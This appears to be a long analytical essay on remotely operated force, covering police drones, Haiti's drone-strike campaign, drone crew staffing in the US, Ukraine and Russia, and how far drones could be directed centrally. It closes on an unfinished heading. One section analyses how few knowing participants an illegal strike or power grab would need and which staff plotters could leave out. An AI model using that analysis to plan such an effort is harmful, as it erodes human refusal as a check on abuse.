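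Police in the Indian state of Haryana used drones to drop tear gas on farmers marching towards Delhi in February 2024. Some farmers flew kites to tangle the drones' rotors. The march stalled at the state border, but the police had also blocked the road with concrete barriers and lines of officers, so the drones were not solely responsible for stopping it. The farmers camped there for more than a year. Punjab's police cleared the camp in March 2025 by sending in officers, who detained the leaders and took down the shelters.

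Drones can deliver tear gas well, and the gas makes an area unpleasant to stand in. In both cases, the crowd came back once the gas had cleared because nobody had occupied the area.

### Guns at borders and checkpoints

Since the late 2000s, Israel has installed remotely operated machine guns in towers along the Gaza fence. Soldiers in a control room watch through cameras and can fire at anyone who approaches. The towers let a few operators cover a long stretch of border, and are perhaps the clearest example of a cordon that needs nobody stationed along it.

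On 7 October 2023 Hamas used small drones to drop explosives on some of the towers and on the communication masts that served them. Fighters then broke through the fence in dozens of places. The army had relied partly on the guns and sensors and had too few soldiers nearby to respond quickly. Soldiers in a garrison that loses its communications can still see attackers and shoot at them.

In 2022 the Israeli army put a remotely operated turret above a checkpoint in Hebron, in the West Bank. It could fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. The army described it as a trial for dispersing crowds and does not appear to have published any results. Soldiers continued to staff the checkpoint because the turret couldn't be used to check identity cards or search bags.

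### Explosive drones in Haiti

Haiti is the only well-documented case of a government routinely using armed drones in what is officially a police campaign. Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé created a task force to fight the gangs that control most of the capital, Port-au-Prince. Il Post's *Come funziona la campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang* (2026) reports that the task force consists of nearly 200 foreign contractors, who work with some Haitian police officers. The contractors belong to Vectus Global, a private military company run by Blackwater founder Erik Prince, and fly first-person-view (FPV) drones like those common in Ukraine.

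Human Rights Watch, an advocacy organisation, counted 1,243 people killed by drone strikes in Haiti between March 2025 and 21 January 2026, according to Reuters' *Hundreds killed in Haiti drone strikes, including 60 civilians* (2026). They included 43 adult civilians and 17 children. More than half of the children died in one attack on a sports centre where a gang was handing out gifts. The researchers used videos and interviews with doctors, relatives and community leaders. Small Wars Journal's *Third Generation Gangs Strategic Note No. 61* (2026) gives 1,243 as a minimum.

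Il Post reports about 140 strikes over the same period, or roughly nine deaths per strike. An FPV drone in Ukraine usually kills one person if it kills anyone. Crowded streets probably explain much of the difference, as Il Post suggests, and some strikes may have used several drones. So many deaths in a crowded neighbourhood also make it harder to believe that only 60 of the dead were civilians.

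The campaign sped up over the winter, from 29 strikes between August and October 2025 to 57 between November and late January, according to Taipei Times (2026). In the last quarter of 2025, security force operations accounted for more than 62% of the people killed or injured in Haiti's violence and gangs for 32%, according to BINUH's *Haiti* (2026), a statement from the UN office in the country. The security forces' figure includes ground operations as well as drones.

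The effect of the strikes is less clear. BINUH credited police operations with stopping the gangs from expanding in the capital in late 2025. But the gangs spread in the countryside, and by March 2026 one in four Haitians lived in gang-controlled areas, according to *Gangs tighten grip on Haiti despite more aggressive policing, UN report finds* (Pelaez-Fernandez and Morland, 2026). Reuters noted that a year into the campaign, the security forces had yet to capture a major gang leader.

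Police operations during 2026 forced gangs out of parts of central Port-au-Prince, although a July report to the Security Council from the United Nations (2026) called the gains "partial and fragile". A clergyman told Il Post that drones had helped police take a mountain checkpoint near Kenscoff, from which they can watch people moving towards the capital. He doubted that there were enough police and soldiers to stay in the neighbourhoods they had recently entered.

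Events over the summer support his doubt. Security forces had driven gang members out of two neighbourhoods, Bel Air and La Saline, but they gradually returned between July and September, according to Global Issues' *Haiti* (2026), which carries a UN News report. Drones can make a street too dangerous for a gang to stand in, but the gang can wait indoors or move away until the drones leave.

Two other foreign forces now operate in Haiti. The Gang Suppression Force, which the Security Council authorised, flies only reconnaissance drones. It made 14 arrests in its first targeted operation, which took place on the ground in June 2026. Salvadoran troops who arrived in late October fly explosive drones, and three of the troops died when a drone exploded while they were handling it. Two Haitian police officers had died in a similar accident in August 2025. Drone operators can stay away from the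 enemy, but people still have to store, arm and launch the explosives.

Drones seem to have harmed fewer bystanders in the later months. BINUH recorded nine residents killed or injured by explosive drones from April to June 2026, down from 32 in the last quarter of 2025. The UN recorded at least 14 for July to September. Strikes became less frequent as gangs left the central neighbourhoods, so the drop doesn't prove the operators took more care.

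### Laws on arming police machines

American law on armed police drones differs by state. A 2015 North Dakota law bans lethal weapons on police drones but does not mention less lethal ones, so state law leaves police free to fit a drone with tear gas or a stun gun. An earlier draft would have banned both kinds of weapon. Virginia's code forbids state and local police to deploy any weaponised drone, with an exception for a rocket and naval site on Wallops Island.

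A 2018 federal law forbids flying a drone that carries a dangerous weapon without the FAA's permission. All three laws cover only aircraft, so none would have stopped Dallas police from using their ground robot. The general rules on deadly force applied to that case, and they require a killing to be justified, whatever the weapon. A grand jury declined to charge the Dallas officers.

A 2021 California law, Assembly Bill 481, requires police to announce plans to acquire drones and other military equipment, get a policy approved by elected officials, and report on the equipment's use every year. This law brought San Francisco's robots to a public vote. It makes it hard for a department to build up a fleet of armed robots in secret, though it doesn't ban them.

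Legal objections may do little to stop a government that wants to use the weapons, as in Haiti. The UN's human rights chief said in October 2025 that the strikes there were disproportionate and probably unlawful, but they became more frequent afterwards. In February 2026 the UN office in Haiti had no sign that anyone was investigating the civilian deaths. The US State Department had licensed Vectus to export its services.

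### What police work requires

Policing may be the hardest kind of force to operate remotely, because officers mostly deal with people they aren't allowed to kill. Four common police tasks show where machines do and don't help.

| Task | What a machine can do | What still needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest | find and follow a suspect, order them to stop, threaten them | confirm who they are, handcuff them, search them for weapons, take them to a station |
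| Search | film a roof, a yard or an open room | present a warrant, open locked doors and cupboards, collect evidence that a court will accept |
| Cordon | watch the approaches, warn people off, shoot those who cross | check papers, let residents and ambulances through, hold back a crowd without killing anyone |
| Detention | watch cells, lock and unlock doors | feed and treat prisoners, break up fights, take them to court |

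A cordon is the easiest of the four to operate remotely, at least for a government prepared to shoot, as the Gaza towers show. Detention is probably the hardest, because it lasts for months and the state has to keep the prisoner alive. Armed drones do nothing to relieve conditions in Haiti's prisons, which held 7,563 people in June 2026, more than three times as many as they were built for. Forty-nine prisoners died there in the first half of the year.

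An arrest also depends on the suspect's choices. Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian drones because they expected to die otherwise. A shoplifter who sees a police drone knows that it will not attack, so he can run. Even an armed drone would add little where courts follow the American rule that police may not shoot a fleeing suspect who poses no serious danger. The drone can follow the shoplifter home, but officers then have to go there to arrest him.

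The expectation holds for arrests, searches and custody, but Haiti is a strong counterexample for killing. BINUH counted more than 5,915 people killed in the country's violence in 2025. The 1,243 drone deaths equal about a fifth of that, although the two counts come from different organisations and cover slightly different months. Armed machines make up a far smaller share of any police force's equipment. A government that would rather kill suspects than arrest them can do much more of its policing remotely, as long as it doesn't also need to keep control of the streets.

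### Fewer officers over more ground

Police departments that use drones argue that the drones let a few officers cover far more ground. In Sterling Heights, Michigan, drones launch from three docking stations in as little as 20 seconds and have helped officers find fleeing suspects, according to FireRescue1's *Mich. city launches first responder drone program for faster scene views* (2026). A pilot programme in Oceanside, California, halved response times for the most urgent calls, according to Police1's *Calif. police announce expansion of DFR system* (2026).

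Police can handle some calls with a drone alone. In a six-month trial in Los Angeles, they handled 10% of calls this way, NationGraph reports. If that means a tenth of the trial's 3,000 flights, it is fewer than two calls a day for the whole city. Another department cleared 41% of 1,200 incidents with only a drone in 22 weeks, or about three a day. This saves officers' time, which matters to departments that are short of staff. A survey cited in the Council on Criminal Justice's *Policing* found that staffing at American police agencies fell by 5.5% between 2020 and 2024.

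The argument is sound for watching and travelling. An officer who doesn't have to drive to a false alarm can go somewhere else, and one who knows which garden a burglar is hiding in needs fewer colleagues to surround him. But a shorter response time can mean only that a camera arrived sooner, and the time until someone can stop a fight may not change. Most calls that end without an officer also needed no force. EFF cites an analysis of the programme in Chula Vista, California, which found that drones often went to low-risk calls, such as those about loud music or homeless people.

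For a government trying to control a hostile population, the closest evidence is Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live. Police there run the most intrusive surveillance in China, mostly with cameras, checkpoints and phone checks. Even so, Xinjiang had 478 police per 100,000 people in 2017, more than twice the national rate, not counting the People's Armed Police. China might have needed even more officers without the cameras, but it evidently wanted both. The cameras also gave the police more work, because officers might have to question, search or detain each person flagged as suspicious.

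## How many people does a remotely operated force still need?

Remotely operated weapons still need people to direct, arm and repair them. About a decade ago, keeping one armed American drone patrol in the air around the clock took roughly 170 to 210 people. An FPV team in Ukraine usually has three or four members, and a Russian staffing table lists nearly as many support staff as strike team members. Automation is reducing these numbers, but it replaces pilots more easily than the people who load and repair the machines.

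For a group trying to seize power, the total matters less than how many of these people would know enough about a mission to refuse it.

### A Reaper mission from order to landing

Clausen's *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial combat air patrol capabilities*, an Air Force account from when the service flew 60 drone patrols a day, describes the people who prepare a Reaper mission. A senior regional commander orders the mission. A squadron's operations director then hands out the airspace plans and rules of engagement and works with the wing's operations centre to find crews, control stations and an airfield. An intelligence analyst studies possible targets and armed groups in the area and briefs the crew. Forecasters check the weather, which can affect drones more than fighters or airliners.

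At the airfield, maintainers inspect the aircraft, fuel it, load its missiles and start the engine. A launch crew near the runway has traditionally flown the take-off and landing over a direct radio link, because the delay in a satellite signal makes both hard to do by hand. A mission crew, often in the United States, flies the aircraft by satellite in between.

Launch crews and mission crews can know very little about each other's work. A retired general told Nieberg (2026), in *Air Force reactivates Reaper drone squadron at Nevada base*, that launch crews "wouldn't do any of the missions". Munguia writes in *SLR*, an Air Force article on satellite launch and recovery, that most other Reaper crews had never launched or landed the aircraft.

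The mission crew consists of a pilot, a sensor operator and an intelligence coordinator. They stay in constant contact with commanders, analysts and lawyers, according to The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015). In a typical missile strike, the pilot fires and the sensor operator keeps a laser on the target until the missile hits.

The Guardian's graphic lists the posts needed to patrol one area for 24 hours with four aircraft. They add up to 212 people.

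| Job | People |
|---|---|
| Maintenance | 77 |
| Leadership | 39 |
| Video analysis | 30 |
| Weapons and tactics | 16 |
| Pilots | 14 |
| Sensor operators | 14 |
| Signals intelligence | 12 |
| Mission coordinators | 10 |

Only 28 of the 212 people, or 13%, fly the aircraft or point its sensors. The graphic doesn't list a lawyer, so the true total is probably a little higher than 212.

### Staff for 135 Reapers

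Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* gives a lower figure of about 170 people per Predator or Reaper patrol. An Air Force spokesman told the magazine that a patrol by the unarmed Global Hawk needed about 260 people, about 160 of them imagery analysts. These figures are out of date, since the Air Force has retired the Predator, but it doesn't appear to have published newer ones.

RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a 2026 guest commentary, says that older drones can need up to 150–200 people each. That is close to the staff of a whole patrol. The older staffing figures for a patrol come to only 43–53 people per aircraft if the patrol uses four aircraft.

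The Air Force had 135 Reapers in May 2026, enough for at most 33 patrols at four aircraft each. Those patrols would need about 5,600 people at 170 per patrol, or about 7,000 at 212. The actual number of patrols would be lower because some aircraft would be in training or repair.

Seven thousand people is only about 0.5% of America's active-duty personnel. But each patrol takes about as many people as a large infantry company and covers only one area. A government that wanted to watch a whole country this way would run out of Reapers long before staff.

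### An FPV team and the people behind it

The most detailed staffing figures for small drones are for Russian units. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026) gives the planned strength of a detachment in Rubicon, Russia's elite drone centre, as 474 people. Each detachment has 30 quadcopter FPV teams of three or four people and 16 fixed-wing FPV teams of four. Another eight teams pair scout drones with loitering munitions. Inside Unmanned Systems' *What Russia’s Rubicon Drone Units Reveal About the Future of Massed Effects* adds a breakdown of the support staff.

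| Part of the detachment | People |
|---|---|
| Strike groups | 247 |
| Repair, ordnance, transport, communications and medical support | 124 |
| Command | 39 |
| Reconnaissance | 35 |
| Defence against drones | 29 |

The Rubicon detachment has almost nine people for each of its 54 strike teams. Inside Unmanned Systems estimates that a detachment at full strength could fly over 400 sorties a day, or a little under one per person. Few detachments probably fly that many, because Rubicon had filled only about 5,000 of its 9,000 posts by spring 2026.

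In December 2025 The Kyiv Independent watched a three-man Ukrainian drone team near Kupiansk. One man armed the drone in a dugout, another flew it, and the third located the Russian soldiers. The target was about four minutes' flight away, but crews take far longer to get into position. By late 2025, according to the Pulitzer Center, they set out almost a day before their shift, drove part of the way, loaded their equipment onto a small ground robot and walked the last 5–12 kilometres.

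The drones also need checking and repair. Jajcay (2025), who served on an FPV team for six months, reports in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* that about a quarter of the drones had a fault that prevented take-off. His team usually discovered the fault while preparing to launch. Software updates fixed some of these drones, and soldiers stripped many of the others for parts.

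More people don't always mean more strikes, because there may not be enough drones for them to fly. A Ukrainian commander told UNITED24 Media that if he were given ten more teams, he wouldn't have drones for them. Russian teams were reportedly launching about 25 FPV drones a day each.

### Long-range drones

According to Euromaidan Press' *Two targets and ammo with one drone*, a Ukrainian crew that strikes vehicles 50–60 kilometres behind the front has four members: a pilot, a navigator, a technician and a sapper, who handles the explosives. Nobody seems to have published the full crew size for drones that fly deep into Russia, but several reports describe parts of the work.

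Ukrainska Pravda's *They set targets deep inside Russia on fire* (2025) describes teams checking warheads and engines and applying antifreeze for a night launch of just over a dozen Liutyi drones, each about four metres long. CNN (2024) reported from an earlier launch, where two pilots in a car followed a Liutyi down the runway for 50 seconds until it took off.

*These drones are hitting Russia's energy sector*, a news report reproduced on a photographer's website, says each launch took less than ten minutes and one mission could involve hundreds of drones. At ten minutes each, launching 200 drones from one runway would take about 33 hours, so such a raid probably needs several launch sites, each with its own teams. Some newer models don't need an airfield. Michigan Public (2026) describes soldiers unloading a drone with a range of 800 to 1,200 miles from a truck on a dirt road.

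### Ground robots

Ground robots are slow, and each trip takes a lot of work. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, followed a supply run by Ukraine's 92nd Assault Brigade. One soldier took the robot towards the front in a van and carried a shotgun in case drones attacked. A second steered the robot while a third navigated. Operators in the unit also rely on video from a Mavic drone overhead, which probably needs its own pilot. Engineers spend about a week adapting each new robot before it can work at the front.

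A robot often makes less than one trip a day. A busy one described by the Lowy Institute made 18 in a month. One reason is charging, which takes about four hours per battery, according to Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats*. A crew short of batteries can wait six to eight hours between trips. If a robot gets stuck in mud, soldiers may have to walk several kilometres under threat of drone attack to recover it. The 92nd Brigade has fitted a robot with a hook to tow broken ones back.

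Soldiers disagree about how hard it is to operate a ground robot. An official told Washington Technology that it is significantly harder than flying a drone and that an aerial pilot can't simply switch (*A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault*, 2026). But a battery commander told Frontliner that the robots are relatively simple, and one of his operators, aged 54, started after a few days of training. The commander's crew mostly delivers supplies, which may be easier than planning an attack.

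### The size of the drone forces

Russia had about 87,000 people in its drone forces at the end of 2025, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute. Ukraine's commander-in-chief put Russia's total at 101,000 in April 2026 (Balachuk, 2026). Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone branch, gave a figure of 114,000 for early May (Buderatskyi and Protz, 2026). Estimates of Russia's target for the end of 2026 range from 165,000 (Balachuk, 2026) to 168,000 (Buderatskyi and Protz, 2026).

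The Foreign Policy Research Institute reports that Russia has been missing its monthly recruitment quotas. Russia's plan requires about 6,500 new people a month, but Brovdi's figures imply growth of 7,000 a month. Transfers from other units could explain the difference, or Brovdi may count people the institute leaves out.

Ukraine's separate drone branch made up 2% of the armed forces in November 2025, according to the President of Ukraine's *Development of the Unmanned Systems Forces and Domestic Drone Production*, and 2.5% by June 2026. Brovdi wants to reach 5%, according to Euromaidan Press' *Second drone brigade in two months*. If the armed forces have about 900,000 people, the branch had about 22,500 in June 2026 and would have about 45,000 at 5%.

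Many Ukrainian drone crews serve outside the branch, and there is no good total for them, so these figures don't show that Russia has five times as many drone soldiers. *Teaching the humans in the loop* (Matlack and Gill, 2026) reports that three volunteer organisations have trained over 250,000 Ukrainian personnel since 2022. But the courses also cover jamming and engineering, and some people may have taken more than one.

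### Who could knowingly refuse?

Many of the people who support a remote strike don't need to know its target. In the Guardian's list of 212 people, the 85 in maintenance and launch crews can do their jobs without knowing it. The 72 mission pilots, sensor operators, coordinators and analysts would normally see the target or the intelligence about it. The remaining 55 are leaders and tactics staff, whose knowledge probably varies.

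Fewer than 72 people could carry out an illegal order, because the 72 work in shifts and some of them aren't physically necessary for a strike. A lawyer can object to a strike and an analyst can warn that the people on the screen are civilians, but plotters could leave both out. A single strike might need only a willing pilot and sensor operator, plus a ground crew that believed it was preparing an ordinary armed flight.

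A longer campaign would be much harder to hide. A Reaper has to land after about a day, and by then its maintainers would probably have heard about an attack on their own capital. They would be too late to prevent the first strike, but they could refuse to rearm the aircraft.

An FPV drone team is so small that most members probably know what they are attacking. The drone manufacturer RSI Europe describes the navigator as the central figure. The pilot relies on the navigator's instructions and doesn't need to follow the wider situation. In the last seconds before impact, the pilot can still see a person through the camera but may not know who it is.

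FPV crews can also refuse orders without admitting it. Jajcay's team hit its target on 43% of the sorties it flew, but on only 20–30% of those its commanders requested, because it turned down some requests over bad weather, faults or jamming. This implies that it declined between 30% and 53% of requests. When such problems are this common, a distant commander would find it hard to tell a real one from an excuse.

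People can refuse to take part in a strike by a preprogrammed long-range drone only before the launch. Someone has to choose the target and load the route, but the soldiers who fuel the drone and check its engine don't need to know where it is going.

For Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian air bases, truck drivers carried 117 drones into Russia without knowing what they were transporting, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The drones launched from boxes on the trucks, so nobody had to set them up near the bases. But President Zelensky said each drone had its own operator, so the attack still needed more than a hundred people who knew they were taking part.

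### Automatic take-off and landing

Automatic take-off and landing has reduced the number of people the Air Force sends abroad with its Reapers. The service used to send about 55 maintainers, plus control stations and other equipment, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*. In exercises, it needed only ten people and a pallet and a half of gear. The remote crew supervises the autopilot and can take over if something goes wrong.

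In July 2021, an Air Force crew in Nevada landed a Reaper over a satellite link with no launch crew at the airfield, according to Air Force Reserve Command's *MQ-9 Agile Combat Employment*. A squadron reactivated in 2026 will use this system on overseas missions, Nieberg reports.

If every patrol in the Guardian's list could do without 45 maintainers and the eight people in the launch crews, each would need 159 people instead of 212, and the 33 patrols would need about 5,200. This is probably too optimistic, because one of the exercises involved only two aircraft for less than two weeks. Four aircraft that flew and fired for months would need more repairs and loading.

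### One pilot for several drones

Most drones in Ukraine still have at least one operator each. An exception is Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit that flies heavy bomber drones and can assign up to five of them to one pilot, according to Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*. A bomber can fly for over 25 minutes each way, but software handles the route, and the pilot connects for only a few minutes to line up each strike. The Ukrainian company Sine Engineering offers a similar system that flies a scout drone to its observation point and back, so one operator can run several.

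When bombers share a pilot, the total number of people falls by a smaller percentage than the number of pilots. Suppose five bombers each had a four-person crew like the one that hunts vehicles behind the front. If they shared one pilot and one navigator but each kept its own technician and sapper, the total would fall by 40%, from 20 people to 12, while the number of pilots would fall by 80%, from five to one.

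Refusal is a weaker safeguard when each pilot can control several bombers, because fewer pilots have to obey, and pilots are among the people most likely to know the target. Suppose a force has as many pilots as bombers, and a tenth of the pilots would obey an illegal order. Those pilots could fly a tenth of the bombers at once if each bomber needed its own pilot, but half of them if each pilot could control five, as long as the ground crews kept loading them.

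### Target tracking and automatic launch

Automatic tracking reduces the work needed for each hit. Once a pilot has picked a target, the software can keep the drone on course if the radio link fails near the ground. A representative of The Fourth Law, which sells such systems, says they make a radio-controlled drone two to four times more effective. If so, a team could hit the same number of targets with a quarter to half as many flights, but the figure doesn't come from a published trial.

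Drones that find targets without a pilot cost more than piloted ones. Sine Engineering's chief executive estimates that a drone that finds and destroys a target as part of a swarm costs $2,000–3,000, compared with about $700 for a piloted night-flying FPV drone with automatic tracking. An army with plenty of pilots may prefer the cheaper piloted drones. The company also argues that one automated drone can replace up to ten simpler ones on difficult missions, which would more than offset its higher price.

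Ground robots are further from operating on their own, because cratered dirt roads have no markings for an autopilot to follow. One manufacturer, DevDroid, lets its robots drive themselves only across short stretches with no signal, and then the operator takes over again.

An officer in Ukraine's 412th Nemesis drone brigade warned that launching interceptor drones automatically from ground robots creates technical problems and takes more people. Someone still has to load the drones onto the robot, charge both machines and fetch the robot if it breaks down.

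## How much of this force could be directed from one place?

Only a small part of today's drone force could take commands from a distant centre. Large armed drones such as the Reaper can, because they fly by satellite link. But most drones Ukraine and Russia use are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which are controlled from a few tens of kilometres away at most. A growing share of them trail a cable back to the control unit. Probably fewer than one in twenty of Ukraine's strike drones could take commands from a distant centre in flight.

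Ukraine publishes more about its drones than most countries do, so the last column of the table covers its strike drones. The percentages are rough estimates for spring 2026.

| Source of commands | Usual distance from operator | Can a distant centre send commands? | If the link fails | Share in Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | up to thousands of km | yes | some large drones fly home | under 1% |
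| Short-range radio | up to about 35 km | only through a ground station near the drone | usually crashes | 60–65% |
| Fibre-optic cable | 15–25 km | not normally | nobody can steer it | about a third |
| Route loaded before launch | up to about 2,000 km | only before launch | no link to lose | at most 5% |
| Onboard autonomy | any | only if the drone also has a long-range link | continues its task | unknown, overlaps with the other rows |

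### Satellite links

Hoehn and colleagues explain that large drones switch from direct radio to satellite links about 50 miles from their base. Some can fly home by GPS if they lose contact, but the control centre then loses the use of the aircraft for that mission. Almost every large armed drone can be directed over a network, but there are few of them.

In 2026 Ukraine began using satellite links widely on cheap drones that fly only once. *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea's highways* (Farrell, 2026) describes two of these drones. The American-built Hornet costs about $5,000 and carries a terminal for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. The Zozulia is the size of a small car, and its operator can be anywhere in Ukraine. Units use both for "middle strikes" on targets about 35 to 300 kilometres behind the front line.

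These strikes were a tiny share of Ukraine's drone strikes in early 2026. ArmyInform's *Inside Ukraine’s Middle Strike Strategy* (2026) reports nearly 350 strikes at a depth of 30–120 kilometres in March. That is about 0.3% of the 105,200 Russian targets that Ukrainian drones hit in February, as reported in *Ukrainian drones hit over 105,000 Russian assets in February* (Pohorilov, 2026). Some of the middle strikes probably didn't use a satellite. The regiment that Farrell visited also flies two types of loitering munition that receive commands by radio, relayed through a second drone.

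The number has probably grown a lot since then. By late April, Ukraine had contracted five times as many middle-strike drones as in all of 2025. But even ten times as many middle strikes as in March would have been less than 2% of the 200,218 drone strikes that the defence ministry counted in June.

### Short-range radio and distant pilots

Most FPV drones are radio-controlled and can reach up to about 35 kilometres behind the front line, according to Farrell. If the link fails, the drone usually crashes unless it has software that can finish the attack.

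Connecting the ground station to the internet lets a pilot sit much further away. Wild Hornets, a Ukrainian company that makes the Sting interceptor drone, introduced a system for this, Hornet Vision Ctrl, in March 2026. The next month, a pilot in another country flew a Sting over northern Ukraine from 2,000 kilometres away, according to *Dyki Shershni video shows Sting interceptor drone being controlled from 2,000 km away* (Levytska, 2026).

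That flight was a demonstration, but pilots also use the system in combat, at distances of more than 500 kilometres. Censor.NET's *New record* (2026) reports that they shot down over 500 targets with it in less than three months, most of them around Kyiv and Odesa. The figure comes from Wild Hornets, and it is small compared with Ukraine's whole air defence effort, which stopped 405 Russian drones in a single night in September.

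The pilot can be far from the ground station, but the station apparently still has to reach the drone by radio. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua gives an operating range of a little over 30 kilometres for the company's equipment. A pilot in Kyiv can therefore fly a Sting near Odesa only if a crew there has set up a station and prepared the drone. A centre can switch its pilots between cities in seconds, but only to places that already have drones.

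### Fibre-optic cable

A fibre-optic FPV drone unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies, and the cable carries its video and commands. Jammers can't block the signal, so both armies want more of these drones. Most units fly them over distances of 15–25 kilometres. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) explains that the equipment on the drone connects directly to the operator's control unit and replaces the radio. If the cable snaps, the drone has no radio to fall back on.

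The cable also makes a drone harder to direct from far away. Engineers could connect the operator's control unit to the internet, as Wild Hornets did with a radio station, but there seems to be no well-documented case of this. Even with an internet connection, somebody would have to set up the control unit within a cable's length of the target.

Estimates of how many drones use fibre vary by date and by what the source counts. The April figures below come from Pavlo Palisa, deputy head of the Ukrainian president's office, as reported in Khomenko (2026), *Ukraine Outpaces Russia in Drone War, Deploying 30% More Strike UAVs*. The September figure comes from Vivdych (2026), *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*.

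| Date | Who uses them | Fibre-optic share | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | forces along the whole front | no more than 15% | all drones | Ukrainska Pravda |
| April 2026 | Ukraine | 32% | strike drones used per day | Khomenko |
| April 2026 | Russia | 24% | strike drones used per day | Khomenko |
| September 2026 | Ukraine's National Guard | 70% | drones the Guard uses | Vivdych |

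The rise from 15% to 32% probably overstates the growth, because the January figure includes reconnaissance drones. The 70% figure is for one force, up from about a fifth, and may not be typical of the army.

Deliveries confirm the growth. Ukraine's procurement agency delivered 374,000 fibre-optic drones in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). That was about 12% of the 3 million FPV drones Ukraine's forces received that year. The agency then delivered over 344,000 in less than four months of 2026, a monthly rate about three times that of 2025. It did this even though the price of fibre had risen sharply, by two to six times according to the defence ministry.

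The Russian figures are less reliable. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia doubles fiber-optic drone production in 2025, ISW says* (2025) gives an output of more than 50,000 fiber-optic drones a month, a number from the head of a Russian drone developer, who had a reason to exaggerate. If Russia made 4 million FPV drones in 2025, fiber-optic models would be about 15% of them.

Cable shipments offer a rough check on the Russian claim. China sent Russia over 500,000 kilometres of fibre in August 2025, according to *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (Safronov, 2026). That is enough for 50,000 drones with 10 kilometres of cable each, or 25,000 with 20 kilometres. The claim is therefore plausible if most of the cables were short or Russia had other supplies.

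Fibre has not replaced radio everywhere. In October 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, cited a Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv as saying that the Russians there still mostly flew radio-controlled FPV drones. The brigade attributed this to a shortage of trained Russian operators.

Safronov reports that a Chinese company now sells 100-kilometre reels of cable in Russia for about $4,515, almost the price of a Hornet with its satellite terminal. A reel this long is heavier than a shorter one, so the drone may be slower and carry a smaller warhead. The longer cable would let an operator sit well behind the front, but each drone would still need its own cable and control unit.

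### Routes loaded before launch

When a long-range attack drone follows only a preloaded route, a distant centre can choose the target and send the route to the launch crew. The centre can't redirect or recall the drone after take-off, so it depends on the crew to load the route it sent.

Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone branch, said in September 2026 that 5% of drone attacks go to Russia and 95% to the battlefield, according to Ukrinform's *«Мадяр»: 95% дронів використовують на полі бою, решту* (2026). The 5% is probably too high as a share of all drones. Five percent of the 10 million drones Ukraine produces a year would be nearly 1,400 long-range drones a day, about three times the 453 that Russia launched on one heavy night in September. A share of 1–2% seems more likely. Some of those drones may have a satellite link as well as a preloaded route.

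### Onboard autonomy

Autonomy makes a drone less dependent on its link, but a distant centre still needs a link to direct it. A drone that finds its own target and has no long-range link is harder to direct after launch than one with a pilot, because nobody can tell it to stop. If it does have such a link, it may be the easiest weapon to direct from one place, because a centre could send a short order to many drones at once instead of steering each one for minutes.

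Nobody seems to publish the number of autonomous drones in use. Most of the autonomy software in Ukraine controls a drone for only part of its flight, so the drone still needs a radio, cable or satellite link for the rest.

### Drones that aren't ready to fly

Before a command centre can use a drone, someone on site has to unpack it, fit a battery and a warhead, and put it where it can take off. Farrell watched soldiers assemble several Zozulia drones in minutes, test the engines, arm the warheads, calibrate the navigation and lift each drone onto a catapult. The distant pilots took over only after the launch.

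Some drones reach their crews defective or in parts. One Ukrainian commander told Ukrainska Pravda that his crew's vehicle made three or four trips under fire to deliver fibre-optic drones that turned out to be defective. Another officer described receiving drones, cable reels and ground stations separately, so soldiers had to glue and solder them together. Manufacturers have since started delivering complete sets.

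Drones also have to reach the front. In March 2026 General Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said that Russia could make more than 19,000 FPV drones a day. Yet Russian forces had used 18% fewer of them in February, according to Militarnyi's *Syrskyi* (2026). He thought Ukrainian strikes on Russia's drone storage sites were the likely reason.

Only a tiny part of the drones in stock are probably ready to launch at any moment. Militarnyi reports that Ukrainian drones flew 293,800 missions in February, or about 10,500 a day. If each drone stood ready for an hour before take-off, about 440 would be ready at a time. An army that receives 4 million drones a year and keeps each for two weeks has about 153,000 in stock.

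The one-hour wait is an assumption, and no army appears to publish the real figure. The mission count includes reconnaissance flights, so fewer than 440 drones would be carrying weapons. But crews sometimes land a fibre-optic drone beside a road to wait for a vehicle, and these drones can stay armed for much longer than an hour. Even ten times as many ready drones would be about 3% of the stock.

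Readiness figures for large aircraft are easier to find, but mostly for crewed ones. Only 25% of American F-35 fighters were fully mission capable in the 2025 financial year, meaning they could perform every mission they were meant for (Scanlon, 2026, *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds*). Many of the others could still perform some. There seems to be no comparable recent figure for the Reaper. At the F-35's rate, about 34 of the 135 Reapers would be fully ready, but the Reaper is a much simpler aircraft and probably does better.

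### Many makers and many controllers

A centre that could reach every drone would still need to send commands each drone can use. More than 160 companies in Ukraine make FPV drones, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine (2026). Manufacturers often design ground stations for their own drones, and these stations may not work with other companies' drones.

Even a single crew struggles with this variety. Hubina (2026) reports in *Ukrainian military introduces universal ground station for fibre-optic drones, says defence minister* that Mykhailo Fedorov, as defence minister, complained of a "zoo" of ground stations for these drones. Dozens of systems were in use at the front, and operators had to carry three to five models to their positions.

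Differences between countries and services also make it harder to direct this force from one place. The Pentagon keeps some small drones on closed networks and exempts small drones from NATO's control standard, so an American headquarters might be unable to fly some of its own units' drones, let alone an ally's.

The way Ukraine buys drones also encourages variety. Ukrainska Pravda reports that Ukraine planned to make about 70% of state purchases in 2026 through an online system in which units order directly from manufacturers. Units can choose what works best in their sector. Designs change quickly, and an officer interviewed by ArmyInform thinks a technical solution may stay useful for only about six months.

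### A shared picture without shared control

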